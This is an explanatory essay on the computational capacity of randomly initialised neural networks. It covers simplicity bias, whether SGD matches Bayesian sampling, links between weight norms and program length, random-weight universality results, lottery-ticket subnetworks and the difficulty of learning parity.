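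In the network with small weights, each additional bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a particular function but doubled the number of functions, so a random draw was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. On this measure, complex functions are fairly common as a group, although each one is extremely rare. Random networks are therefore simple less often than the grayscale images suggest.

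A random network might well compute something complicated, but that doesn't show that typical weights run interesting computations. High complexity here only means that the compressor can't find a pattern in the 128 answers, which is also true of 128 coin flips. The high-complexity group contains so many functions that most of them must be irregular tables with no short rule behind them. The chance of getting a particular algorithm named in advance depends on the tiny probability of its own function, not on the size of the group.

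### Whether training follows the same odds

These measurements describe networks before training. Researchers have disagreed since the first experiments about whether they also predict what training produces. Some think that, among the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent mostly finds the one that occupies the largest volume of weight space. Others think gradient descent has important biases of its own.

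One way to compare random networks with trained ones is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that fit the training examples. The functions that remain have the same odds relative to one another as before. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared these odds with the results of training. For each task, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks and recorded how each one labeled a set of test examples. The tasks included classifying handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, and the networks included convolutional and recurrent designs.

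Training most often found the functions that random sampling favored. The sampling probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the match held to a good approximation for several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior, rather than a special property of gradient descent, is the main reason networks generalize. The training method and its settings caused smaller differences.

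Training examples can rule out even a function with a very high prior probability if it is wrong often enough. A function that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has about a one in 100 million chance of agreeing with 64 randomly chosen examples. In the 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the examples. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for both the strongly and the weakly biased network.

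Experiments with other training methods also support the first side. Teney and colleagues cite work by Chiang and colleagues in which gradient-free methods produced networks that generalize as often as gradient descent does. Teney and colleagues also found that a network's complexity before training strongly predicts its complexity afterwards.

This evidence is limited, however, because Mingard and colleagues could only estimate the sampling odds. Nobody can draw enough random weights to fit a realistic set of images, so they used Gaussian processes, a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated random sampling in finite-width networks in 2020, found larger differences. The comparison also covers only the labels on a limited test set, not the networks' internal steps.

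The Gaussian process model leaves out feature learning, in which training reshapes a network's inner layers to represent useful properties of the data. Mingard and colleagues think feature learning probably explains much of the advantage of neural networks on large datasets. They also suggest that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases that come from the training method. For Furman's pseudorandom functions, the odds that random weights compute a function must differ greatly from the odds that training finds it.

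The evidence supports the first side for small classification tasks, and it fits Furman's guess that the prior accounts for most, though not all, of networks' inductive bias. The evidence is much weaker for large language models, the systems most likely to contain elaborate algorithms. Neither view makes unselected algorithms likely, because training that follows the prior tends to produce simple functions that fit the data. If training departs from the prior to build something more elaborate, the training process itself favored that result.

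### Simple functions and general procedures

These experiments measure simplicity as visible regularity in a function's output, but a function with a very short program can lack that regularity. The rule for addition in clock arithmetic, for example, takes one line to write, but the answer repeatedly climbs and drops back to zero, so it counts as complex on a measure based on smoothness. The usual bias towards smooth functions makes this procedure harder to learn. Teney and colleagues found that networks biased towards greater complexity did better on this kind of task.

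A test for prime numbers has the same problem, because the list of primes below 128 compresses fairly poorly. If random weights were especially likely to produce short programs of this kind, some functions would have both high probability and high measured complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no such functions in their samples. Seven inputs are too few to settle the matter, because a table of all 128 answers takes only 128 bits, and a program that tests for primes may be no shorter. But the result gives no sign of the bias toward short programs that the argument needs.

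The functions that random weights favor are poor candidates for general algorithms. Always answering 0 and copying one input are simple and work on any input, but they solve hardly any problem that someone would want an algorithm for. Long multiplication is general in a more demanding sense because it has to coordinate many steps.

Searching the hidden units as well as the output doesn't make finding a particular function much more likely. In a plain feedforward network, each hidden unit is effectively the output of a shallower random network, so it has a similar bias. A layer with a thousand units raises the probability at most a thousandfold, which makes little difference when the probability for each unit is $10^{-30}$.

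In the networks that researchers have measured, random weights often compute very simple functions and sometimes compute irregular ones that nobody could have predicted. A typical setting of the weights in these networks does not have a fair chance of running whatever the substrate can express. If a trained network of this kind contains a procedure as elaborate as long multiplication, the procedure almost certainly came from training.

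## Whether a preference for small weights is a preference for short programs

Universality would matter more if training favored short programs. A list of memorized cases grows with every example it covers, so a learner that favored short programs would switch from the list to a general procedure once it had been trained on enough examples, even if nobody had that procedure in mind. The switch would be possible only if the substrate could run the procedure, so expressive power would help explain what a trained network contains.

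### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internals of neural networks, proposed in a talk that deep learning is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction. *Proof idea*, his later sketch of how one might prove this, starts from an ideal Bayesian learner. The learner begins by treating every setting of the weights as equally likely, then shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well.

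Bushnaq hoped to show that the weights of a recurrent network, or of a transformer that rereads its own output, behave like the fixed-length programs in Hubinger's example. In that example, short programs take up most of the space because their unused bits can have any value. The Bayesian learner would then be a version of Solomonoff's learner with limited time and memory.

The proposal also assumes that SGD roughly imitates the Bayesian learner. Bushnaq called SGD a "bargain bin" approximation and did not try to prove this assumption. He also noted that SGD can't do everything the Bayesian learner can, such as parity learning, where the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s.

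Every learner needs some preference among the functions that fit its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this in clock arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits, but so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which gives f(0) = 9 instead of 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit in all.

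Program length can break the tie, but it depends on the programming language. For data of any fixed length, someone could design a universal language in which any function they choose has the shortest program. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can already look up. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, Solomonoff's learner with this access can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. For a partly trained network, the vantage point may include its weights, so a program that reuses an existing routine would count as short.

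Their theorem concerns a learner that nobody can run. They see signs that modern AI systems approximate this learner, but say it is not yet known whether the bias in networks' weights extends to all short programs.

### Bushnaq's error bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved a bound for the Bayesian learner. The learner receives inputs one at a time and gives a probability for each yes-or-no label. At the start, all weight settings in some large box are equally likely. Pick any setting w* in the box. Let V be the fraction of the box whose networks give log-probabilities within ε bits of those from w* on every possible input. Then, over N labels,

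$$\text{learner's loss} \le \text{loss of } w^* + \log_2 \tfrac{1}{V} + N\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts from the probability the learner gives to the whole series of labels, which is an average over the box. Networks close to w* make up a fraction V of that average, and each loses at most ε bits per label compared with w*.

Suppose w* predicts well, V is $2^{-1000}$ and ε is 0.001. Over a million labels, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than w*, or 0.002 bits per label. It achieves this without being given w* in advance.

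Bushnaq's bound holds even when inputs come from different sources, such as when a classifier that has seen only outdoor photographs starts to receive indoor ones. To allow for this, Bushnaq counts a network as close to w* only if it agrees with w* on every input that could occur. The bound assumes exact Bayesian updating, which gradient descent doesn't perform.

The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and doesn't refer to programs. To connect it with Solomonoff induction, someone would have to show that every short program occupies a large share of the box. Bushnaq states a conjecture of this kind, in which the learner predicts almost as well as any program within its time and memory limits. The gap equals the program's length plus a fixed amount for the machine that runs it.

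Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He also tried and failed to prove it for transformers with a chain of thought, even though they can run such programs. The difficulty is that unused weights, unlike a short program's unused bits, are not completely free. Adding a strongly negative constant to a spare neuron's input switches the neuron off, which frees its other weights but restricts the constant. His attempted proofs kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 2, each ten extra bits of program would reduce the guaranteed share of the box about a millionfold instead of a thousandfold.

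A comment on *Proof idea* raises a more general objection. In Solomonoff's theory, program length matters because Solomonoff chose a prior based on it, and the same kind of error bound holds for any other prior. With continuous weights, the bound also contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The size of this term depends on how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. That rate may be related to program length, and the commenter cites a result of this type for a continuous version of Turing machine codes. But the relation doesn't follow just because a network can run every program, which is a serious problem for the argument from universality.

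### Storing a program in a pattern of weights

Another approach is to study which networks have the smallest weights. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors networks with a small norm, which measures the total size of the weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that for one kind of universal network, the smallest possible norm is tied to the length of the shortest program.

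The network is a looped transformer. Each round adds a blank position to its context, so its memory can grow, and the network decides for itself when to stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a given function. Among the networks θ that compute this function, the smallest norm satisfies

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K},$$

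where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' sizes raised to the power p (the sum of squares if p is 2). The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

Every non-zero weight has size at least δ, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights, and equals it when they all have size δ. The theorem therefore amounts roughly to a count of the non-zero weights a program needs.

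To show that a network can't use far fewer non-zero weights, Musat turns the network back into a program. In a network with m non-zero weights, any neuron without a non-zero incoming weight always outputs zero and can be deleted. At most about m neurons remain, so each weight matrix has at most about m rows and m columns. A program can then list the non-zero weights, using $\log_2 m$ bits for each weight's column and, on average, a fixed number of bits for its row and value. Including a fixed routine for simulating transformers, the program has about $m \log_2 m$ bits. For a million non-zero weights, the column numbers take about 20 million bits. If the shortest program has K bits, then m can't be much less than $K/\log_2 K$.

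The other half of the proof stores a program in the positions of the non-zero weights. An 8 × 8 matrix with exactly three non-zero entries, all equal to δ, can take 41,664 forms. That is more than $2^{15}$, so three weights can hold any string of 15 bits. In a larger matrix, each position carries more information. The network then runs the program as follows:

1. Two pointers mark a row and a column of the matrix. In each round, the network reads the entry at that place and moves the column pointer along. At the end of a row, it moves on to the next row.
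2. It copies each entry into the new blank position at the end of its context, until the whole matrix is there.
3. A fixed interpreter decodes the program from these entries and runs it on the input.

The interpreter needs a fixed number of weights, whatever the program, and the pointers need comparatively few when the program is long. Both halves of the proof give the same leading term. The logarithm appears because almost all the information in a non-zero weight is its address, and longer programs need longer addresses.

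Convergence to the limit is very slow. With the matrix size Musat chose for the proof, a million-bit program takes about 375,000 non-zero entries, although $K/\log_2 K$ is only about 50,000. The theorem also relies on non-zero weights having a minimum size δ, so that a small norm implies a small number of them. When weights can take finely spaced values, ordinary weight decay tends to leave many of them tiny instead of exactly zero.

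Musat also applies the theorem to training with a penalty on the norm. For the network with the lowest sum of prediction loss and penalty, the length of its shortest program plus the bits needed to correct its predictions approaches the minimum achievable as tasks become more complex. This holds only if the strength of the penalty grows with the logarithm of that minimum, although a rough estimate of the minimum is enough.

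A learner that reached this optimum would be very likely to replace a long enough list of cases with a short general procedure. But like Furman's preference for simple programs, the theorem counts against computation that the task doesn't need, because deleting the weights that do it would lower the norm. Musat's construction contains a universal interpreter, but the theorem doesn't require the smallest network to have one.

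### Random weights in ever larger looped networks

The smallest network for a function may be extremely rare among random ones. Musat therefore asked whether random weights in these looped networks also favor short programs, and found a partial negative answer. He considered networks of growing size in which every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change as the networks grow. The result depends on the average number of non-zero weights in a network.

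If that average grows without limit, the probability that a network's norm lies below any fixed bound approaches zero. This happens with standard ways of choosing initial weights, because they make practically every weight non-zero.

If the average number of non-zero weights stays finite as networks grow, almost no network produces any output. To produce output, a network needs at least one internal value with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never include such a pair. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among 100 million, the chance that a network ever produces output or halts is at most one in 5,000.

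So independent draws never produce the many small, working networks that a prior like Solomonoff's seems to require. Making a network's probability fall exponentially with its norm doesn't work either. The number of functions with a norm of about $m$ grows roughly as $m^m$, faster than any fixed exponential rate can offset, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

The negative result is limited in scope. A network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, for instance if many of its weights are redundant. Musat leaves open whether networks with unlimited numbers of non-zero weights favor short programs in some other way, and he doesn't study networks whose size is itself random. The result is also consistent with the strong bias towards simple functions that researchers have measured in ordinary fixed-size networks without loops. But it does show that a theorem about the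 smallest network can't be used as evidence about a typical one.

### Small circuits and short programs

Most networks in use have separate weights for each layer and no loop within a pass. For networks of this kind with residual connections, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a norm to circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function to a given accuracy. The norm adds up the sizes of the weights, but counts a weight more heavily if it has a larger effect on the output.

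If this norm is small, one can delete most of the network's connections without changing the output much, then translate the rest into a circuit. Halving the allowed error requires keeping about four times as many connections. Conversely, a network can imitate a circuit by taking the smaller of two values for AND, the larger for OR, and the negative for NOT.

The two translations don't match exactly. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the norm guarantees only a circuit with up to about a million gates, ignoring constants. Jacot thinks the gap may arise only for functions with very irregular intermediate steps. The norm also penalizes abrupt changes in the output, so a sharp threshold, which is trivial for a circuit, requires a large norm in such a network.

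Jacot says that small circuits and short programs part ways when a program runs for much longer than its own length. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's cellular automata, provides an example. Put 100 cells in a ring and ask for the value of one cell after a million steps. Suppose that a learner has 10,000 examples, and compare a list of those examples with the rule itself:

| Solution | Length as a program | Size as a circuit without loops |
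|---|---|---|
| List of 10,000 examples | about 1 million bits | about 1 million gates |
| Rule 30 for a million steps | a few hundred bits | about 500 million gates |

The program can reuse the rule, but the circuit needs a separate copy of it, about five gates, for every cell at every step. A smaller circuit might exist, but there is no obvious way to get one from the rule. A preference for short programs therefore selects the rule, which is right on every new row. But until there are about five million examples, the circuit for the list is smaller than the circuit for the rule, so a preference for small circuits selects the list, which fails on new rows.

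Bushnaq makes the same distinction in *Proof idea*. He expects the volume of good weights to reflect something like circuit size in a network without recurrence, and something closer to program length in a recurrent network or a transformer that rereads its output. A single pass through a standard transformer has no recurrence, so circuit size is the relevant measure. Any preference for simplicity that acts on a single pass therefore disfavors a general procedure more with each step it takes, which weakens the case for long-running algorithms in particular.

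### Whether training finds the short solution

Musat's theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't cover how training moves towards it. Small transformers trained on modular addition with weight decay do switch from memorized sums to a general method, but that is only one kind of task. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent can minimize a norm like his, but hasn't yet. He is optimistic mainly because averaging several functions that are hard enough to approximate never produces one much more complex than they are. Problems with this property, called convexity, are usually much easier for gradient descent. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the methods people use in practice minimize Jacot's norm.

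Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested the optimizer directly. They designed training objectives that sum the bits needed to describe the weights and the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. They proved that, for some of these objectives, the lowest total comes within a fixed number of bits of what the best program could achieve, as the number of layers and the context length grow without bound. Their proof places the program in a learned prompt and uses the remaining weights, shared between layers, as an interpreter.

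How an objective penalizes weights strongly affects whether it favors short programs. When Shaw and colleagues considered storing the program in the feedforward layers instead, the number of weights grew with the square of the program's length, and so did their bound on the description length. The penalty in Musat's construction doesn't grow this way because weights of zero add nothing to the norm.

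For the experiment, they trained transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, then tested them on strings outside the training range. They also used a compiler to build a set of weights that solves the task by a general method:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy outside the training range |
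|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Under the new objective, the general solution counted as more than 3,000 times shorter, yet training from random weights never came close to finding it. So a preference for short programs can be built into the objective and still have little effect on what training finds. Parity is a hard test because a network that tracks all but one of the bits does no better than chance, so partial solutions give gradient descent little guidance.

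Parity may not be the whole explanation, since the same problem appeared when Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network only to copy its input. Under their objective, weights have a short description if they fall into a few tight clusters, as they did in the solution built by hand. During training from random weights, the clusters merged into a single broad cluster, and the description stayed long. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that prevent this merging, or for objectives that are easier to optimize.

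## What can be drawn out of an untrained network

With ordinary inputs, a network with random weights practically never computes a complex function chosen in advance. But several research teams have kept a network's internal weights random, changed only the inputs and how they read the outputs, and obtained arithmetic, bracket matching and even universal computation. These results are the strongest evidence from random networks for the idea that algorithms are present before anyone selects for them, but how strongly they support it depends on how much of each algorithm the inputs supplied.

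### Following rules from a prompt

This line of work began with a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that it can run a universal machine called a Lag system, which consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system applies the rule for the first two symbols, adds the result to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is ABD and the rule for AB gives C, the next string is BDC.

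Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow. The simulation is very slow because the string rotates in only one direction. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the left takes 200 steps, and moving it one cell to the right takes 980,400.

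The researchers put copies of the whole rule list into Gemini's prompt, followed by two symbols, and experimented with the wording until the model gave the right output for all 2,027 pairs. Because they had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, checking each rule once proved that it can simulate the machine on any input, as long as the text-generating loop keeps moving a two-symbol window along the string and appending the answers.

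At each step, the model only has to find an entry in a list and copy it. Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a 4-gram model, a table of which symbol follows each sequence of three, can simulate any Turing machine under the same procedure. Universality in this sense is therefore easy to achieve, even for a table in which nobody would look for hidden algorithms. Gemini achieved it by interpreting rules that people had typed in.

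### A codebook for random weights

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, removed both the training and the typed rules. They first cut the Lag system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols and repeated the prompting result with Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, so that others could check it. Then they turned to small networks with random weights.

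These networks received a vector (a list of numbers) for each symbol instead of a list of rules. The researchers call the full set of vectors a codebook. To apply a rule, they fed the vectors for two symbols into the random network and rounded its output to the nearest vector in the codebook. The result had to be the vector for the correct symbol, and the next output had to be the vector for a special halt symbol.

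Lewandowski and colleagues kept the random network frozen and searched only for a codebook. They trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to learn the codebook by gradient descent, using the errors on all 1,857 rules for every update. They tested three designs of frozen network: one based on attention, one recurrent, and one that adjusts a layer of its own weights as it processes input. The tests used 30 random initializations. With 64 numbers per vector, every run of every design produced a working codebook within 20,000 updates, and some needed only about 1,000.

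They conclude that training improves a language model's "programmability", meaning how easily a user can get the computation they want, but does not give the model its ability to compute. They add that a suitable prompt exists for any computable behavior, so one can in principle blame the prompt when a language model fails at a reasoning task.

The proof shows that these random networks can run any program, given the right codebook and unlimited memory for the string. But as with any interpreter, the prompt for a given task may have to contain the entire program.

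### Random interiors with trained embeddings

A transformer starts with an embedding layer, which turns each token and its position into a vector, and ends with an unembedding layer, which turns the final vectors into scores for the next token. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only these outer layers. The two layers in between kept their random weights. The networks learned four tasks:

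- adding two numbers modulo 199;
- finding the value that goes with a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The results below are median test accuracies over ten runs. The width is the number of values in each internal vector.

| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Only the unembedding trained, width 1,024 |
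|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The networks learned solutions similar to those in fully trained ones. In modular addition, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, like hours on a clock face. In the search task, one attention operation linked each value to its marker, and another connected the final marker to the matching value. Researchers had already found this kind of mechanism, called an induction head, in ordinary language models.

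Zhong and Andreas also found limits. They gave networks of width 128 a random table of 262,144 entries to memorize. A fully trained network got 80.5% of the entries right, while one with a random interior got 4.5%, or about 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. On a collection of simple children's stories, a network with a random interior and width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, despite having roughly 14 times as many trainable parameters. The sentences written by the network with the random interior were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

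In another test, networks with random interiors were trained to imitate other small networks. They imitated very narrow networks well, but the error rose steeply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Zhong and Andreas suggest that the trained embeddings steer the computation into a few of the network's many internal directions, where the random weights happen to do something suitable. This works for tasks that need only a few directions.

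### The theorem behind the experiments

A theorem in *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) helps to explain these results. If a transformer made only of attention layers is wide enough and its internal weights are drawn at random, then with probability 1 one can choose an embedding that makes it reproduce any given smaller transformer exactly. The theorem requires the two to have the same number of layers and of attention operations, or heads, per layer. The proof extends to networks with residual connections and a common type of feedforward layer, but not to standard layer normalization.

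The embedding does this by carrying the smaller transformer's weights. Liu and colleagues also designed an interior by hand that has only 0s and 1s as weights and only routes blocks of the embedding to the right places. With a random interior, finding the embedding requires solving a system of equations, but the smaller network still comes from the embedding.

The required width is enormous for deep networks. A network with 12 heads in each of 12 layers has $12^{12}$, or about nine trillion, possible paths through its heads, and the construction needs at least one number per path in every token's vector. Liu and colleagues proved that any method of copying the smaller network's attention patterns needs a width of at least $12^6$, or about three million.

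A suitable embedding can exist without being easy to find. Liu and colleagues trained embeddings for a task that chains up to four searches, each starting from the result of the last. Networks with only random attention layers in their interiors got 29% to 35% right, where guessing would give 20%. Adding residual connections and layer normalization raised this to between 86% and 96%, even though the theorem doesn't cover the normalization. They attribute the plain networks' low scores to the difficulty of finding a suitable embedding, since those networks were wide enough for the theorem to apply.

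Hsu and Lai (2026) went further by fixing the embedding as well. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* steered a single random attention layer with a soft prompt, which consists of freely chosen vectors placed before the input. Earlier results on prompting, such as *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), relied on specially constructed weights, but Hsu and Lai proved that with almost any random weights, the layer can approximate functions that meet a mild smoothness condition.

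In this construction, each prompt vector encodes one sample point and the function's value there. Attention then averages these values, giving more weight to points near the input. The prompt is therefore a table of the function, and the random layer interpolates between its entries. The table has to be long when inputs can vary in many ways. With ten dimensions of variation, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors, even for the smoothest functions in the theorem.

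### Subnetworks of random networks

An older line of research deletes connections instead of changing the inputs. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained on its own to match the full network. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) that some subnetworks perform well without any training of their weights.

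Their method gives every weight a score. Gradient descent adjusts the scores while the weights keep their random values, and only the highest-scoring weights in each layer remain in the network. They kept 30% of the 69 million random weights in an image network and reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of photograph. An ordinary trained network about the size of the reduced one scored the same.

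When Ramanujan and colleagues kept nearly all the weights, the outputs were random. In smaller experiments, accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. They also use the number of subnetworks to argue that good ones exist. Any particular subnetwork has a tiny chance of being good, but a wide network contains so many that at least one almost certainly is.

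*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proved that, for any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that roughly matches it without training. This first proof required a very large random network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) and *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) showed that the number of random weights or neurons needed per target weight grows only logarithmically.

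An example shows the idea behind the smaller number. Suppose the target weight is 0.5 and the random network contains the weights 0.61, −0.34, 0.22 and 0.87. Keeping the first three and deleting the fourth gives a sum of 0.49. Ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, and each additional number doubles that count, so the best sum quickly gets very close to the target. Recording which numbers to keep takes about as many bits as writing down the target weight to the same precision. The mask, which is the full record of which weights to keep and which to delete, is therefore another way of encoding the target network.

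Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) extended the approach in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applying different masks to a single random layer to build a translation system. With a pretrained embedding, it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one standard test. *Slot Machines* (2021) replaced deletion with a choice among several random values for each connection. With eight values to choose from, a six-layer network outperformed conventional training on small images. Choosing one of eight values takes three bits per connection, so this amounts to training a network with three-bit weights.

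### Counting the bits in a choice

All these experiments kept some weights random, but each included a search for a prompt, a codebook, an embedding or a mask. One can measure how much such a search might have contributed. Suppose that there are $2^k$ options, and that with an option picked at random, a random network computes the desired function with probability p. Then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one option works}) \le 2^k p.$$

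If a search that chooses k bits practically always succeeds, the probability p that a random network computes the function without any selection must be at least about $2^{-k}$. This is because a specific k-bit choice has a $2^{-k}$ chance of turning up at random. With k = 10, that would be impressive, because at least about one random network in a thousand would compute the function. With k = 10,000, the search could succeed even if p were so small that no random network would ever compute the function in practice.

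| Experiment | What the search chose | Size of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini running the Lag system | a prompt with 2,027 rules | about 16,000 bits for the rules' outputs |
| Random networks running the Lag system | 250 vectors of 64 numbers | 16,000 numbers |
| Random transformer, modular addition | embedding and unembedding | 203,776 numbers |
| Random image network | which 30% of 69 million weights to keep | about 61 million bits |

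These figures are upper limits on the information the search supplied, since many options may work equally well. If a million different masks would work, the search needs to supply about 20 fewer bits. A closer estimate has to start from the task.

In modular addition, the circles in the embedding matter because going a steps and then b steps around a circle leads to the sum of a and b. On a single circle, this works only if neighboring numbers always differ by the same amount modulo 199, which is true of 99 orders of the 199 numbers. A random order has this property with a probability of about $2^{-1222}$. Gradient descent, rather than the random interior, arranged the numbers this way, using the correct sums. So a large part of what makes this an algorithm for modular addition is in the embedding.

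For the Lag system, listing the outputs of the 1,857 rules takes about 15,000 bits, which would fit in the codebook even at one bit per number. The rules are very regular, though, so the size of the Turing machine behind them may be a fairer measure. Its table has 29 active entries with 60 possibilities each, or about 171 bits. The chance of getting this particular table at random is still only about $3 \times 10^{-52}$. Many other tables are also universal, so the chance of getting any one of them is higher, but Lewandowski and colleagues didn't measure how often a random codebook works.

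### Being able to compute and computing

A network can be made to compute X if some input or encoding leads to X, but it is computing X only if this happens with the inputs and encoding it actually has. Showing that a network can be made to compute X therefore doesn't show that it is computing X.

When Zhong and Andreas left the embeddings random and trained only the unembedding, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%, about what guessing would give. If the random interior had been adding numbers in any easily readable form, training the unembedding should have revealed it. The addition appeared only after training changed the embeddings. *Slot Machines* similarly notes that a randomly initialized network is unlikely to perform well on a given task before any selection.

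Unlike Putnam's mapping for the rock, a working codebook gives the right result for every rule, and therefore for strings nobody has tried. The random network does run the Lag system, but only in combination with a codebook that people selected for that purpose.

In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the embeddings along with all the other parameters, so it also selects computations, but only those that lower the loss. These experiments therefore help explain how training could arrive at useful procedures, but give almost no explanation of how it could arrive at useless ones.

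### What the random weights contribute

A good reply to this is that if a small adjustment to the input and output layers is enough to produce ten-digit addition, most of the machinery must already have been in the network. Zhong and Andreas describe the target behavior as already implemented in the random network, up to a choice of encoding. In their modular addition network, training adjusted about 0.2 million parameters and left 25.2 million random.

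The reply is partly right. Embeddings and unembeddings handle one token at a time, so the random layers must combine the two numbers. The outer layers also didn't simply store the answers. A full table of sums modulo 199 takes about 300,000 bits, or half that ignoring the order of the two numbers. At the 0.41 bits per trainable parameter that Zhong and Andreas measured in the memorization task, the outer layers could hold only about 84,000 bits. The networks also got every sum in the test set right, though none of those sums were in the training data.

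The random layers, however, supply generic operations. They compare vectors, mix them and transform the results nonlinearly in many ways, and the embedding selects the few that suit the task. The effect of width supports this reading. At width 16, a random interior scored 1.3% on modular addition, but a fully trained network scored 97.2%. Sixteen dimensions are enough for a procedure that training has built, but a random interior needs far more to provide a wide enough choice of operations. So a wide random network can contain every operation a task needs without specifying how to combine them.

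To show that a random network already contains a particular algorithm, someone would have to extract it by making a choice that takes far fewer bits to specify than the algorithm does. If a search through a million prompts (20 bits) regularly produced a procedure that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the other 980 or so would have to come from the network or from the fixed way of reading it. None of these experiments comes close to that. The successful case with the fewest trained numbers is the parentheses task with fixed position vectors, which still trained 8,192. At 0.41 bits each, these could hold about 3,400 bits, which is probably more than a program for checking parentheses needs.

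Trained language models often meet this standard. A user can get a paragraph translated by typing "translate this into French". That request is too short to contain French vocabulary and grammar, so they must be in the weights. Lewandowski and colleagues use "programmability" to mean how easily a user can get such behavior, and they treat it as separate from the ability to compute. But when a short request produces a long and specific computation, the weights hold most of the program. Random weights practically never hold it, so training must have put it there.

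## Which algorithms gradient descent learns

The argument's third premise is that training preserves or raises the chance of whatever the substrate can express. Researchers test this by training networks on tasks with a known correct algorithm and checking whether gradient descent finds it. They usually look for length generalization, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training, because a network can't achieve it by memorizing training cases.

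### Parity

Even a shallow circuit can easily express parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s). In a harder version, only some of the bits count, and the learner has to work out which ones from labeled examples.

Suppose the strings have three bits and all three are relevant. Of the four strings that begin with 1, two are odd (100 and 111) and two are even (101 and 110). Of the two that begin with 11, one is odd and one is even. So a network that has learned to use all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than chance.

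The same problem appears in the gradient. Here odd is written as −1 and even as 1, and a weight's slope is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. With squared error, the labels affect the gradient only through the average of label times slope. For n bits there are $2^n$ possible parity rules, one for each choice of relevant bits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the squares of these averages sum over all the rules to the mean square of the slope. If that mean square is 1, a typical average has a size of about $2^{-n/2}$. For 40 bits this is about one in a million, and distinguishing it from zero takes about a trillion random examples.

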